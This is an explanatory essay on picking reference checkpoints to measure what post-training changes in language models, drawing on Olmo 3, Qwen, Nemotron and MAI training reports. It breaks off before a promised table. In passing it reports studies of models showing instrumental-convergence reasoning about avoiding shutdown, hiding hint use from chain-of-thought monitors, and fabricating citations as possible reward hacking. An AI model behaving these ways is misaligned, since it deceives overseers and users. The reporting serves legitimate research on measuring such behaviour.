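# Choosing a reference checkpoint when measuring what post-training changed

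## Training stages and the checkpoints they leave

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts. Training has several stages, during which developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The early stages produce a model that continues text. The last stages, together called post-training, turn that model into an assistant that follows instructions, or into a "reasoning" model that writes out its working before it answers.

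Much research asks what post-training changes, particularly whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or mostly brings out abilities the model already had. The usual method is to compare the finished model with an earlier checkpoint, called the reference checkpoint. Researchers usually choose the released base model, which is whatever checkpoint the developer publishes under the name "base".

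In an invented example, a finished model solves 80 of 100 test problems, its released base model solves 55, and a copy saved earlier in the same training solves 20. The gain is 25 problems measured from the released base model and 60 measured from the earlier copy. Both figures are correct, but the second includes the 35 problems gained between those two checkpoints, so it helps to know what training usually happens between them.

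### One model from random weights to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps unusually complete public records of how it trains its models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and they released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. This is the sequence for Olmo 3 Think 7B, the smaller of the two versions that reason step by step:

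| Stage | Amount of data | Checkpoint it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | End-of-pretraining checkpoint |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Midtrained checkpoint |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | Olmo 3 Base, the released base model |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.27 million examples | SFT checkpoint |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 200,000 pairs of responses | DPO checkpoint |
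| Reinforcement learning (RL) | About 105,000 prompts | Olmo 3 Think |

Pretraining, the long first stage, uses mostly text that people wrote for other people, such as web pages, academic papers and computer code. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Formally, training minimizes the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The data need no labels because the text itself supplies the correct next token. The final checkpoint contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may continue a question as if it were the opening line of a forum thread.

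The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and developers vary it on a schedule. For Olmo 3 7B, it rose from zero to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 updates, then fell along a modified cosine curve to a tenth of that peak. Annealing means lowering the learning rate towards zero near the end of a stage, often while switching to selected data. As the updates get smaller, the weights settle and scores tend to improve. Ettinger and colleagues found mid-run scores hard to trust for this reason. With the 7B model, they worked around the problem by annealing to zero at regular intervals to measure the model's quality, but doing so with the 32B model took too much compute.

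A pre-anneal checkpoint is one saved before annealing began, and how easy it is to find depends on the learning rate schedule. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) describe the common schedules in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Under warmup-stable-decay, the learning rate stays constant for most of pretraining and drops only in a brief final phase, so the last checkpoint from the constant phase is clearly pre-anneal. Under a cosine schedule, the rate falls for nearly all of pretraining, so whether a checkpoint is pre-anneal is a matter of degree.

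Olmo 3's next stage was midtraining, which kept the next-token prediction objective but changed the data. The new mix contained better web pages and papers, along with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. About 6 per cent of the tokens were instruction data (prompts with responses) and about 8 per cent were reasoning traces (worked solutions written by other language models). Ettinger and colleagues included these to prepare the model for post-training. The learning rate went back up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly seven times its value at the end of pretraining, and then fell linearly to zero.

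For the 32B model, they ran midtraining twice with the data in different orders, then averaged the two sets of weights because the average scored better than either run. This merged checkpoint, or "soup", works well as a model, but neither run had these weights at any step.

Long-context extension raised the length of the training sequences from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. About a third of the data in this stage was long documents, and the rest came from the midtraining mix. The learning rate rose and then fell to zero again, and the checkpoint at the end was Olmo 3 Base. So the model called "base" had already been trained on instruction data and reasoning traces in two separate stages, and its learning rate had reached zero twice. The order of stages varies between developers. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1 had long-context extension before midtraining, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 had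 it afterwards, and GLM 4.5 had it only after SFT.

Post-training starts with SFT, which uses example prompts paired with desired responses. For Olmo 3 Think, two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses. The objective is still to predict the next token, but a chat template of special tokens now marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the loss counts only the response tokens, so the model is trained to answer prompts but not to write them (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*).

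DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between the log-probabilities the model gives them. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. They switched from SFT to DPO because, by this point, more SFT on the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, whereas training on the contrast between good and bad responses still improved it.

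In RL the model writes a group of responses to each prompt instead of imitating existing ones, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Each response affects training in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. If all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. No program can score open-ended chat this way, so Ettinger and colleagues used another language model as a judge.

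The institute also trained two other kinds of model from the same base. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without written-out reasoning, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero was trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Annealing also happens during post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2 1B, a smaller model from the previous generation. In its runs, the learning rate fell to zero three times, at the end of midtraining, SFT and DPO. Only RL used a constant rate, a low 5 × 10⁻⁷. The label "pre-anneal" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the stage.

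### What "base" used to mean

The older account of training has two stages. Pretraining on raw text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Chan and colleagues still define a base model as one pretrained only on unlabelled text. They describe midtraining as further training on a smaller, higher-quality set of unlabelled text, usually about a subject such as mathematics or code.

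Chan and colleagues argue that the mistakes of base models are poor evidence about how post-trained models reason. Training on raw text rewards plausible continuations, whether or not they are correct. Good textbooks print wrong answers to explain what is wrong with them, so a model that reproduces this pattern, including the wrong answer, is doing what it was trained to do. SFT differs because the text after the assistant marker is always meant to be a successful response, and the marker itself should never have occurred in pretraining.

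This is a good argument about a checkpoint trained only on raw text, but many recent releases, including Olmo 3 Base, have also trained on other kinds of data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists question-answer pairs and instruction data among the data regularly used in midtraining. It cites work in which instruction data making up 1 per cent of the training samples greatly reduced the amount of SFT needed later.

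Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) that frontier models in general now have a midtraining stage, naming Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among coding models. In their own recipe, a tenth of the midtraining tokens are agent traces, which are records of a model using tools to carry out a task. They format these traces with the chat template and compute the loss only on the assistant's turns. Their recipe therefore introduces both the chat template and the selective loss, which Chan and colleagues associate with SFT, before SFT begins.

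*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, reports that labs now mix reasoning traces into the pretraining data itself. The researchers trained models from the first update on SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that contains instructions, answers and reasoning, and used no SFT or RL. They also trained two comparison models of the same size on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, and neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers until after a separate post-training stage. Pretraining has no end point in the SYNTH models, so it makes little sense to look for their "base" checkpoint.

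### A working definition of midtraining

Developers use the word "midtraining" loosely. Tu and colleagues found that it meant multilingual and long-document training for phi-3.5, a controlled shift in the data for Yi-Lightning, and annealing combined with a new data mix for OLMo 2. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it broadly enough to cover all three, as any phase between pretraining and post-training.

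Liu and colleagues describe midtraining data as typically more specialized than pretraining data, often including code, mathematics or text in instruction format, with some general pretraining data kept in the mixture. The phase is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, which they write as |D_pre| > |D_mid| > |D_target|, where D_target is the post-training dataset. The general data distinguish midtraining from continued pretraining, in which a developer typically switches a model entirely to specialized data such as medical text. They treat continued pretraining as the limiting case of midtraining, with no general data.

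The definition usefully leaves out the learning rate. *ReMiT* (2026) treats "mid-training" and "annealing" as the same phase, marked by better data and a learning rate that falls faster. These two changes often occur together. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes restarting training on new mixtures while the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

Annealing and the introduction of chat data can happen separately. Singhal and colleagues kept the learning rate constant throughout midtraining after a brief warm-up. In some of their runs, Yano and colleagues annealed models on the same educational web text that they had used from the start. An early checkpoint may therefore be annealed but not trained on chat data, or trained on chat data but not annealed, so choosing a clean reference requires checking both.

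### Three families of reference

Because "base" is such a loose term, researchers have to choose the reference checkpoint deliberately. The alternatives to the released base model fall into three groups.

One possible reference is the pre-anneal checkpoint, which comes from the studied model's own training. A developer can publish it without releasing anything else, but without the training data, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what the model had been trained on by then.

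A fully open release includes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can take the checkpoints on either side of SFT or midtraining and look up what the model trained on in between. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus alongside Olmo as releases of this kind. Few such releases exist, and a researcher studying a particular closed model can't check its training this way.

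The remaining option is to train the reference oneself. A control branch is a run that starts from the same checkpoint as the studied run and differs only in the factor under test. Liu and colleagues trained one by continuing to train a copy of their model on ordinary web text for as many tokens as the other copies spent on specialized mixtures. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, kept the starting checkpoint, recipe, data order and random seed fixed, and replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout Olmo 3's midtraining data. The researcher knows what separates the two models because they introduced the difference. This method requires computing time for at least one extra training run, which is a good reason to keep such runs short. Wang and colleagues did most of theirs on 10 billion tokens, a tenth of what Olmo 3's own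 midtraining used.

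## Stating which change is to be measured

Before choosing among these references, a researcher has to decide what "changed" means, because "What did post-training change?" can mean at least four questions that need different references.

One possible question is what a single stage did, for example whether RL made a model better at mathematics. The reference should then be the checkpoint from which that stage started. For the RL stage of Olmo 3 Think, that is the DPO checkpoint. If the question is what the developer's whole post-training did, the reference should be the released base model.

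A researcher may instead want to measure the effect of all assistant-shaped data (instructions with responses, chat transcripts, reasoning traces and records of tool use), wherever it entered training. Much of that effect can come before post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested checkpoints from successive pretraining stages on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, with eight attempts at each of 500 tasks. The success rate was 10.15 per cent after the second stage and 27.30 per cent after the third, which introduced records of agents at work and longer training sequences. Using the end of pretraining as the reference would leave out this gain.

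A broader question is what everything after raw web text changed, which also includes the effects of better web pages, the falling learning rate, any merging of checkpoints and the long-context extension. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports results for probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, trained to recognize truth in Olmo 3. Between the end of pretraining and the released base model, the probe's error fell from 0.151 to 0.111 in the 7B model and from 0.103 to 0.072 in the 32B model. These gains came before post-training, but assistant-shaped data need not have caused them. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) makes a similar comparison for OLMo 2 7B on a test of learning from examples in the prompt. The model ranked the correct answer first on 53 per cent of prompts at the end of pretraining and on 69 per cent in the released base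 model. The researchers note that they cannot separate the effect of further training from that of the new data.

The last question is how the finished model differs from a text predictor. Answering it requires describing the difference, not explaining its cause, so the reference need not be an ancestor of the finished model. The reference should be a good text predictor, trained on raw text alone for a comparable number of tokens and then annealed on the same kind of text. If it were only half-trained, some of the difference would come from its incomplete training.

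| Question | Suitable reference | For Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|
| What did one named stage do? | The checkpoint from which the stage started | For RL, the DPO checkpoint; for post-training as a block, Olmo 3 Base |
| What did all the assistant-shaped data do, wherever it entered? | A control branch that repeats the earlier training without that data, or else the last checkpoint before the data entered | A repeat of midtraining and long-context extension without instruction data or reasoning traces, or else the end-of-pretraining checkpoint |
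| What did everything after raw web text do? | The last checkpoint trained only on raw text | The end-of-pretraining checkpoint |
| How does the finished model differ from a text predictor? | A model trained to completion on raw text alone | The end-of-pretraining checkpoint after further training and annealing on web text, which a researcher would have to run |

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a model passes through checkpoints c₀, c₁, …, cₙ, and m is a measurement that gives one number for each of them, such as the percentage of test problems solved. Then

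m(cₙ) − m(c₀) = [m(c₁) − m(c₀)] + [m(c₂) − m(c₁)] + … + [m(cₙ) − m(cₙ₋₁)]

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A study that uses a later reference cₖ gets the same sum without its first k terms. Its estimate is the full change minus whatever happened between c₀ and cₖ.

How the omission distorts the estimate depends on which way the earlier training moved the score. In these invented cases, the model always starts at 20 and finishes at 50:

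| What midtraining did | Before midtraining | Released base | Finished model | Full change | Change from released base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the score | 20 | 35 | 50 | +30 | +15 |
| Lowered the score | 20 | 10 | 50 | +30 | +40 |
| Raised it past the final level | 20 | 70 | 50 | +30 | −20 |

A late reference is not necessarily the cautious choice, because it overstates the change if the omitted training moved the score in the opposite direction from the full change. Even if the directions match, the estimate has the wrong sign when the omitted training moved the score by more than the full change.

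In real models, a behavior can become less common in one stage of training and more common in the next. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports how often four Olmo 3 checkpoints, after following a hint they had been given, concealed this in their written reasoning. Concealment fell significantly from the pretrained checkpoint to the SFT checkpoint, rose slightly with DPO and barely changed during RL. Someone who used the SFT checkpoint as the reference would find that post-training made the model less transparent, and would miss the earlier improvement.

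The sum also requires the same test at every checkpoint. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) showed five OLMo 2 1B checkpoints a record of a failed move and measured how much this reduced the log-probability per token of playing the move again. The reduction was −0.52 for the released base model, so the record made the failed move more likely. After DPO it was −0.12, which is close enough to zero to be noise. DPO contributed +0.30 of the total change of +0.40, which leaves about +0.10 for SFT. These figures come from giving every checkpoint the same plain-text format. When the post-trained checkpoints were given their own chat template, the DPO step came to +0.46. If a study changes format between the base model and the later checkpoints, the difference will include the effect of the format.

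Percentage reductions, ratios and standardized effect sizes don't add up in this way, so it helps to report the raw score at each checkpoint as well. To account for random variation, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) repeats the post-training run with different random seeds and counts a difference from the base model only if it exceeds the variation between the repeats.

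### Before-and-after and with-and-without

People who evaluate public programmes have a similar problem. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice* defines the effect of a programme P on an outcome Y as

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

which is the outcome with the programme minus the outcome for the same people, at the same time, without it. The guide includes an invented example in which farmers borrow money for fertilizer and their rice yield rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare. If there was a drought that year, the yield would have fallen without the loans, so the loans did more than the 100 kilograms suggest. According to the *Handbook on Poverty and Inequality*, what evaluators really want is a comparison of "with" and "without", not of "before" and "after".

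A language model's weights change only through training, so comparing the checkpoints before and after a stage shows the effect of running that stage instead of stopping. But researchers often want to know what a stage contributed to the finished model. To find out what SFT contributed to Olmo 3 Think, they would have to compare the finished model with one trained from the same base with DPO and RL but without SFT. The change in score during SFT doesn't measure this, because DPO and RL might have worked differently without SFT.

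A training stage S turns starting weights θ into new weights S(θ), and its effect on a measurement m is m(S(θ)) − m(θ). This effect depends on θ, so "the effect of DPO" may not be a single number.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed this in a controlled experiment. They made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source, and then gave all six identical SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copy trained on safety text and the copy trained on ordinary web text were within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy but by 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. An RL stage produced the same kind of divergence.

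The gap nearly disappeared when the 500 million tokens were only a few hundredths of a per cent of the earlier training, so a small batch of late data probably matters little in a full-size model. But midtraining is a larger share than that. Olmo 3's was about 1.7 per cent of its pretraining, compared with about 1 per cent of the earlier training for the special data in Lu and colleagues' main experiment.

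A checkpoint that scores higher before a stage can even be a worse starting point for it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares the same RL started from three checkpoints in the SFT of a 30B model, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data. The runs from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints collapsed, although the 16-pass checkpoint had scored higher than the 8-pass one before RL.

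Model size matters as well. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of continuations that a model treats as plausible at each step. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced it by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13B version, SFT reduced it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent, so a researcher who had studied only one size would have been wrong about which stage had the larger effect in the other. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) gives one possible reason why effects don't carry over. A change in a model's later layers may work only because training also changed the earlier layers that feed them.

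Measuring a training stage's effect well does not isolate the effect of the training method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B's failures on a recall test fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 during SFT, then barely changed. The paper calls this comparison observational because it does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The game study's researchers likewise could not tell whether DPO itself or the particular preference data caused the improvement.

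The World Bank's guide describes the ideal comparison as a perfect clone who misses the programme. Control branches are useful because a checkpoint, unlike a person, can be copied, but the control must go without the treatment. Econometricians use the term "forbidden comparisons" for those in which the control group has also been treated. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) gives an example in which one group goes from zero to two units of treatment while its control goes from zero to one. The standard estimate is then 2δₘ − δₗ, where δₘ and δₗ are the effects of one unit on the treated group and on the control. If one unit adds 10 points to the treated group and 25 to the control, the estimate is −5, even though the treatment helped both groups. A "web text" control branch could have this flaw if its text contained many pasted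 chatbot conversations.

### What RL did to one Olmo 3 model

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for signs of it in 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think 7B: the SFT and DPO checkpoints, 13 from within RL and the final model. They gave each one the same 76 tasks, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed this kind of reasoning. The rate was 25.00 per cent after SFT and 38.16 per cent after DPO. The apparent effect of RL depends on which of the two serves as the reference and on where the comparison ends:

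| Endpoint | Rate | Change from SFT | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL step 200 | 46.05% | +21.05 points | +7.89 points |
| RL step 600 | 31.58% | +6.58 points | −6.58 points |
| Final model | 11.84% | −13.16 points | −26.32 points |

At step 600, the SFT and DPO references give opposite answers. With either reference, the answer also changes sign between step 200 and the final model. The DPO checkpoint is the right reference for measuring what RL did, because RL started there. Compared with that checkpoint, the completed RL stage removed this kind of reasoning from a net 20 of the 76 tasks. Alparslan and colleagues tested the difference between SFT and the final model, which is only 10 tasks. That understates the effect of RL because DPO had added 10 tasks in between.

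The late decline is better supported than the early peak. One task is worth about 1.3 points, so the disagreement at step 600 comes from five tasks in each direction, well within the margin of error. The peak of 46.05 per cent at step 200 is a single high reading between 34.21 per cent at step 175 and 38.16 per cent at step 275. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the responses at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. The paper's abstract and results section give different p-values for the drop from SFT to the final model, all between 0.009 and 0.03. In the 32B version, the rate fell from 35.53 per cent after SFT to 22.37 per cent at the end, but without a DPO measurement we can't tell how much of that drop was due to RL.

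The series starts at SFT, so it can't show what post-training as a whole did. Post-training would have raised the rate overall if Olmo 3 Base had scored 5 per cent, but lowered it if the base model had scored 40 per cent. SFT could have changed the rate a lot, since most of the responses in its training data came from two other reasoning models. The series also leaves out any effect of the instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining.

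### Treating the released base as stage zero

Many studies include the base model and number the stages from there. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 900 questions of 12 checkpoints from three model families: two sizes of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute post-trained from Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 13B. In the main statistical model, the released base was stage 0, SFT stage 1, DPO stage 2 and the final model stage 3. On questions about real but rarely cited works, the estimated probability of a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 per cent at stage 0 to 56.7 per cent at stage 3.

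Numbering the stages in this way implies equal steps, but most of the increase in fabrication came with SFT. When Naboulsi estimated each stage separately, the odds of fabrication were 10 times the base model's after SFT, 17 times after DPO, and still 17 times after the final stage.

The low starting point is also partly an artefact. Only 5.3 per cent of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, against 76.3 per cent for the final version, and an answer without citations can't contain an invented one. Naboulsi describes the base figures as a floor due partly to base models not following the instruction. The comparison from stage 0 therefore measures a mixture of learning to cite on request and learning to cite things that don't exist.

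Stage 0 also means only that the developer called the checkpoint a base model. One of three checkpoints that Naboulsi added to the study was the released base of Qwen2.5-72B. Asking for citations reduced fabrication in the three original base models, from 7–23 per cent of answers to 0–7 per cent, but raised it from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent in the Qwen base model, much as it did in post-trained models. Naboulsi doesn't know why, and kept the model at stage 0 because the study assigns stages by the developer's label.

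One explanation is that the Qwen model's earlier training may have included instruction data. If so, part of the effect under study was already in the reference, and the comparison subtracted it. With three extra checkpoints, the estimated rise on rarely cited works fell from 51.9 to 36.7 points, although two of the three were post-trained models, which may account for some of the drop.

### Comparing gaps between generations

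Comparing one generation of models with the next is harder still, because the reference changes along with the finished model. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments, using about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The score is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each person's actual response, so lower is better. In all three families they tested, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, post-trained models almost always scored worse than their own base models.

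Binz and colleagues also found that the gap grew with each generation of Qwen. Measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), the gap was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. They take this as a sign that newer post-training methods push models further from human behaviour.

That is possible, but the base models also got better at predicting people from one generation to the next. Suppose an older base model scores 1.70 and its assistant version 1.72, while a newer base model scores 1.60 and its assistant version 1.68. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.08, yet the newer assistant predicts people better than the older one did. In general,

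gap(new) − gap(old) = [assistant(new) − assistant(old)] − [base(new) − base(old)]

so a widening gap can come from either bracket. Cohen's d adds another complication, because it can change when the spread of the scores changes, even if the difference in averages does not.

The base models' training data may have changed too. If a developer moved instruction data from post-training into midtraining, the gap between base and assistant could shrink while the total effect of the data stayed the same. So although the gap grew in Qwen, the total effect may have grown faster, more slowly or not at all. This doesn't affect the finding within each generation, as long as the claim is about the released base model and not about a pure text predictor.

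A cleaner test of the trend would apply both the old and new post-training recipes to both the old and new base models. If the new recipe widened the gap on both bases, the recipe would be responsible. This test requires a model family with public post-training data, such as Olmo.

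## Finding out what a released base model was trained on

The comparisons so far have relied heavily on Olmo because anyone can look up its training data. For most other models, a researcher has only a checkpoint labelled "base" and a technical report. The audit should start with the report, which can settle questions that test prompts can't. Behavioral checks can then look for exposure that the report leaves out. If the released base is unsuitable or doesn't exist, the researcher has to choose a substitute and word the claim to match it.

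### Reading the technical report

The things to look for are instruction data, text written by chat models, reasoning traces and RL, at any stage of training before the checkpoint labeled "base". The names of the stages don't reliably show where these were used. In *The Base Model is Dead*, Varun Singh (2026), who leads pretraining at the AI company Arcee, argues that "pretraining", "midtraining" and "post-training" have become less informative now that conversations and agent traces can appear in any of them. He prefers to ask whether a model is learning to predict supplied text or learning from rewards.

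A base model can also learn from the output of RL-trained models without going through RL itself. Some of the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, so Olmo 3 Base had imitated an RL-trained model before its own RL began. It's worth recording separately whether a checkpoint went through RL and whether it trained on text from a model that did.

Alibaba's Qwen2 shows why the search has to cover the whole report. The introduction to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the base models as pretrained but not aligned to human preferences, which sounds like the older meaning of "base". But the part on pretraining data ends by saying that the team mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to improve instruction following, as it had for earlier Qwen models. The team also used existing Qwen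 models to filter out poor data and write new pretraining text. The report gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell how much the base models had already learned of what post-training usually teaches.

For the next generation, Qwen2.5, Alibaba again used chat models to filter pretraining data and to write some of it. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that earlier exposure explains the odd behavior of the Qwen2.5-72B base model in Naboulsi's citation study.

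Models of different sizes in the same family can also be trained on different data, so an audit of one checkpoint doesn't cover the others. Yang and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2 model on 12 trillion tokens with a looser quality threshold, and the other dense models on 7 trillion tokens with a stricter one. They made their mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, by expanding the 7B model and training it on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

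NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is much more specific. NVIDIA pretrained the 550-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens in two phases. The paper's chart of the data mix includes three categories whose names begin with "sft", covering general, scientific and code data. Together they make up 14.7 per cent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 17.1 per cent of the last 5 trillion. That is about 3 trillion tokens of SFT-style data, roughly half the number of tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B. Since the first phase already contains this data, using a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell wouldn't avoid it.

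NVIDIA also used Qwen3 models to write factual questions based on Wikipedia articles and step-by-step reasoning about moral scenarios. To test another set of synthetic questions and answers, the developers added it to 100 billion tokens of further pretraining on a Nemotron base checkpoint. The score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while average mathematics scores barely moved. A study that used such a checkpoint as its reference would miss any gain of this kind. (The questions were modelled on the training splits of public benchmarks, which raises a separate worry about leakage.)

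The released Nemotron base also differs from the final checkpoint of that run. NVIDIA created a large set of merged checkpoints and chose one that averaged weights over a window of 500 billion tokens. It then trained the merged model on 33 billion more tokens to handle longer inputs, with more SFT-style data in the mix.

Microsoft AI, by contrast, pretrained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens with no synthetic text from language models, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*. The company also tried to remove AI-written pages from the web data. Language models helped clean some documents, but they could only keep or delete passages. Midtraining used 3.55 trillion tokens, all selected from the same corpus, and the model had seen no reasoning traces before RL. Going by the published descriptions, it is the cleanest of the four.

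It still isn't a model of ordinary web text, because code made up 54.6 per cent of its pretraining mix and general web text only 14.9 per cent. Singh puts the web share for GPT-3 at about 85 per cent, though he counts slightly different categories. Midtraining moved the mix further towards science, mathematics and code. The web pages also run up to September 2025, well after people began posting chatbot output online, and no filter will have caught all of it.

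To choose the training mix, Microsoft AI trained small models on many candidate mixtures and scored each mixture by how well the model trained on it predicted held-out texts, including transcripts of people using AI models. MAI-Base-1 didn't train on those transcripts, but they indirectly influenced its training data, because the team favored data that made such transcripts easier to predict.

If a report mentions none of these kinds of data, the right entry in the audit is "unknown". Qwen2's disclosure is a single sentence, which a developer could easily have left out.

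### What behavioral checks can show

The useful property of a check is how much more often exposed models show the behavior than clean ones do. In odds form,

odds after the check = odds before × P(result | exposed) / P(result | clean)

Suppose, for illustration, that a base model is equally likely to have been trained on chat data or not. If 90 per cent of models trained on chat data answer a plain question, but 60 per cent of the others do too, a model that answers is only 60 per cent likely to have been trained on chat data. Now suppose half of the models trained on chat data produce chat-template tokens, and only 1 per cent of the others do. Producing the tokens raises the probability to 98 per cent, while not producing them lowers it only to about a third, so the check can be nearly decisive when the tokens appear but weak when they don't.

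**Answers to bare questions.** If a model answers a plain question, where a text predictor may continue it like a forum thread, that is weak evidence of instruction data, because raw text also contains plenty of questions followed by answers. An, Kim and Kim (2024) hypothesized in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* that pretraining can itself teach a model to understand instructions. They tested this by fine-tuning models on responses alone, so that the fine-tuning could not teach the link between instructions and responses.

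Scale also complicates the check, because Microsoft AI notes that the ability to handle multiple-choice questions usually emerges in pretraining only at a surprisingly large scale. A small model may fail only because of its size, and a large model that succeeds may have learned the format from web pages. The best comparison is with a documented model of similar size, using the same questions and several samples per question.

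In the forum post *Base LLMs refuse too*, researchers tested base models on 100 harmful instructions from a public test set. The models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones, against 90 and 3 per cent for their chat versions. The researchers also used a steering vector (a direction added to a model's internal activations) from a chat model to turn refusal on and off in a base model. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, they concluded that chat fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that the base model already contained. For LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, they found evidence against this.

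Commenters on the post asked whether these were really base models. One suspected that the developers had done some safety fine-tuning before release, and suggested testing a model with known training data, such as Pythia. Another cited the Qwen2 report's sentence about instruction data and thought the same was probably true of Qwen 1.5. A defender correctly answered that all of these models had still learned by predicting the next token, but the objection was about which text they were trained on. One of the post's authors agreed that the training of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 is less transparent and accepted this as a limitation.

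One participant then tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The model refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused 100 per cent, although many of its replies were poor or nonsensical. One person who replied couldn't find any examples of such refusals in the Pile. Other readers suggested that a model predicting what an "assistant" would do would predict that it refuses harmful requests, and would probably predict fewer refusals from a "henchman".

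So a refusal doesn't establish that a base model was trained on assistant data. The gap between 13 and 48 per cent is suggestive, but the models also differ in size, age and prompt format, and one change of prompt shifted Pythia's refusal rate by much more than that. Whatever the cause, chat training added 42 percentage points of refusal relative to the released base models, and a before-and-after study that assumed base models never refuse would have attributed all 90 to it.

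**Claims to be an AI assistant.** A base model that says it is a language model built to help people has probably read text by or about chatbots. The claim alone doesn't show whether that text came from a developer's instruction data or from ordinary web pages. The date of the data helps, because a model whose corpus ends before November 2022 can't have learned the habit from ChatGPT, while one trained on pages from 2025 could have learned it from many of them. If a base model gave the name of its developer's own unreleased assistant, that would be stronger evidence of instruction data, because few web pages would mention the name yet.

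**Chat templates and special tokens.** The special tokens of a chat template should not occur in raw text, so a base model that writes them unprompted has almost certainly trained on formatted conversations. A researcher can check by sampling continuations of ordinary text and counting the special tokens, or by putting a question inside the template and seeing whether the model answers and then ends its turn.

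A model can pass this check and still have trained on a lot of instruction data, as a small trial by Ettinger and colleagues makes clear. Before fixing the midtraining mix for Olmo 3, they did short annealed training runs, called microanneals, on instruction data from Tülu 3. The versions differed in how they marked the turns. The scores are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code:

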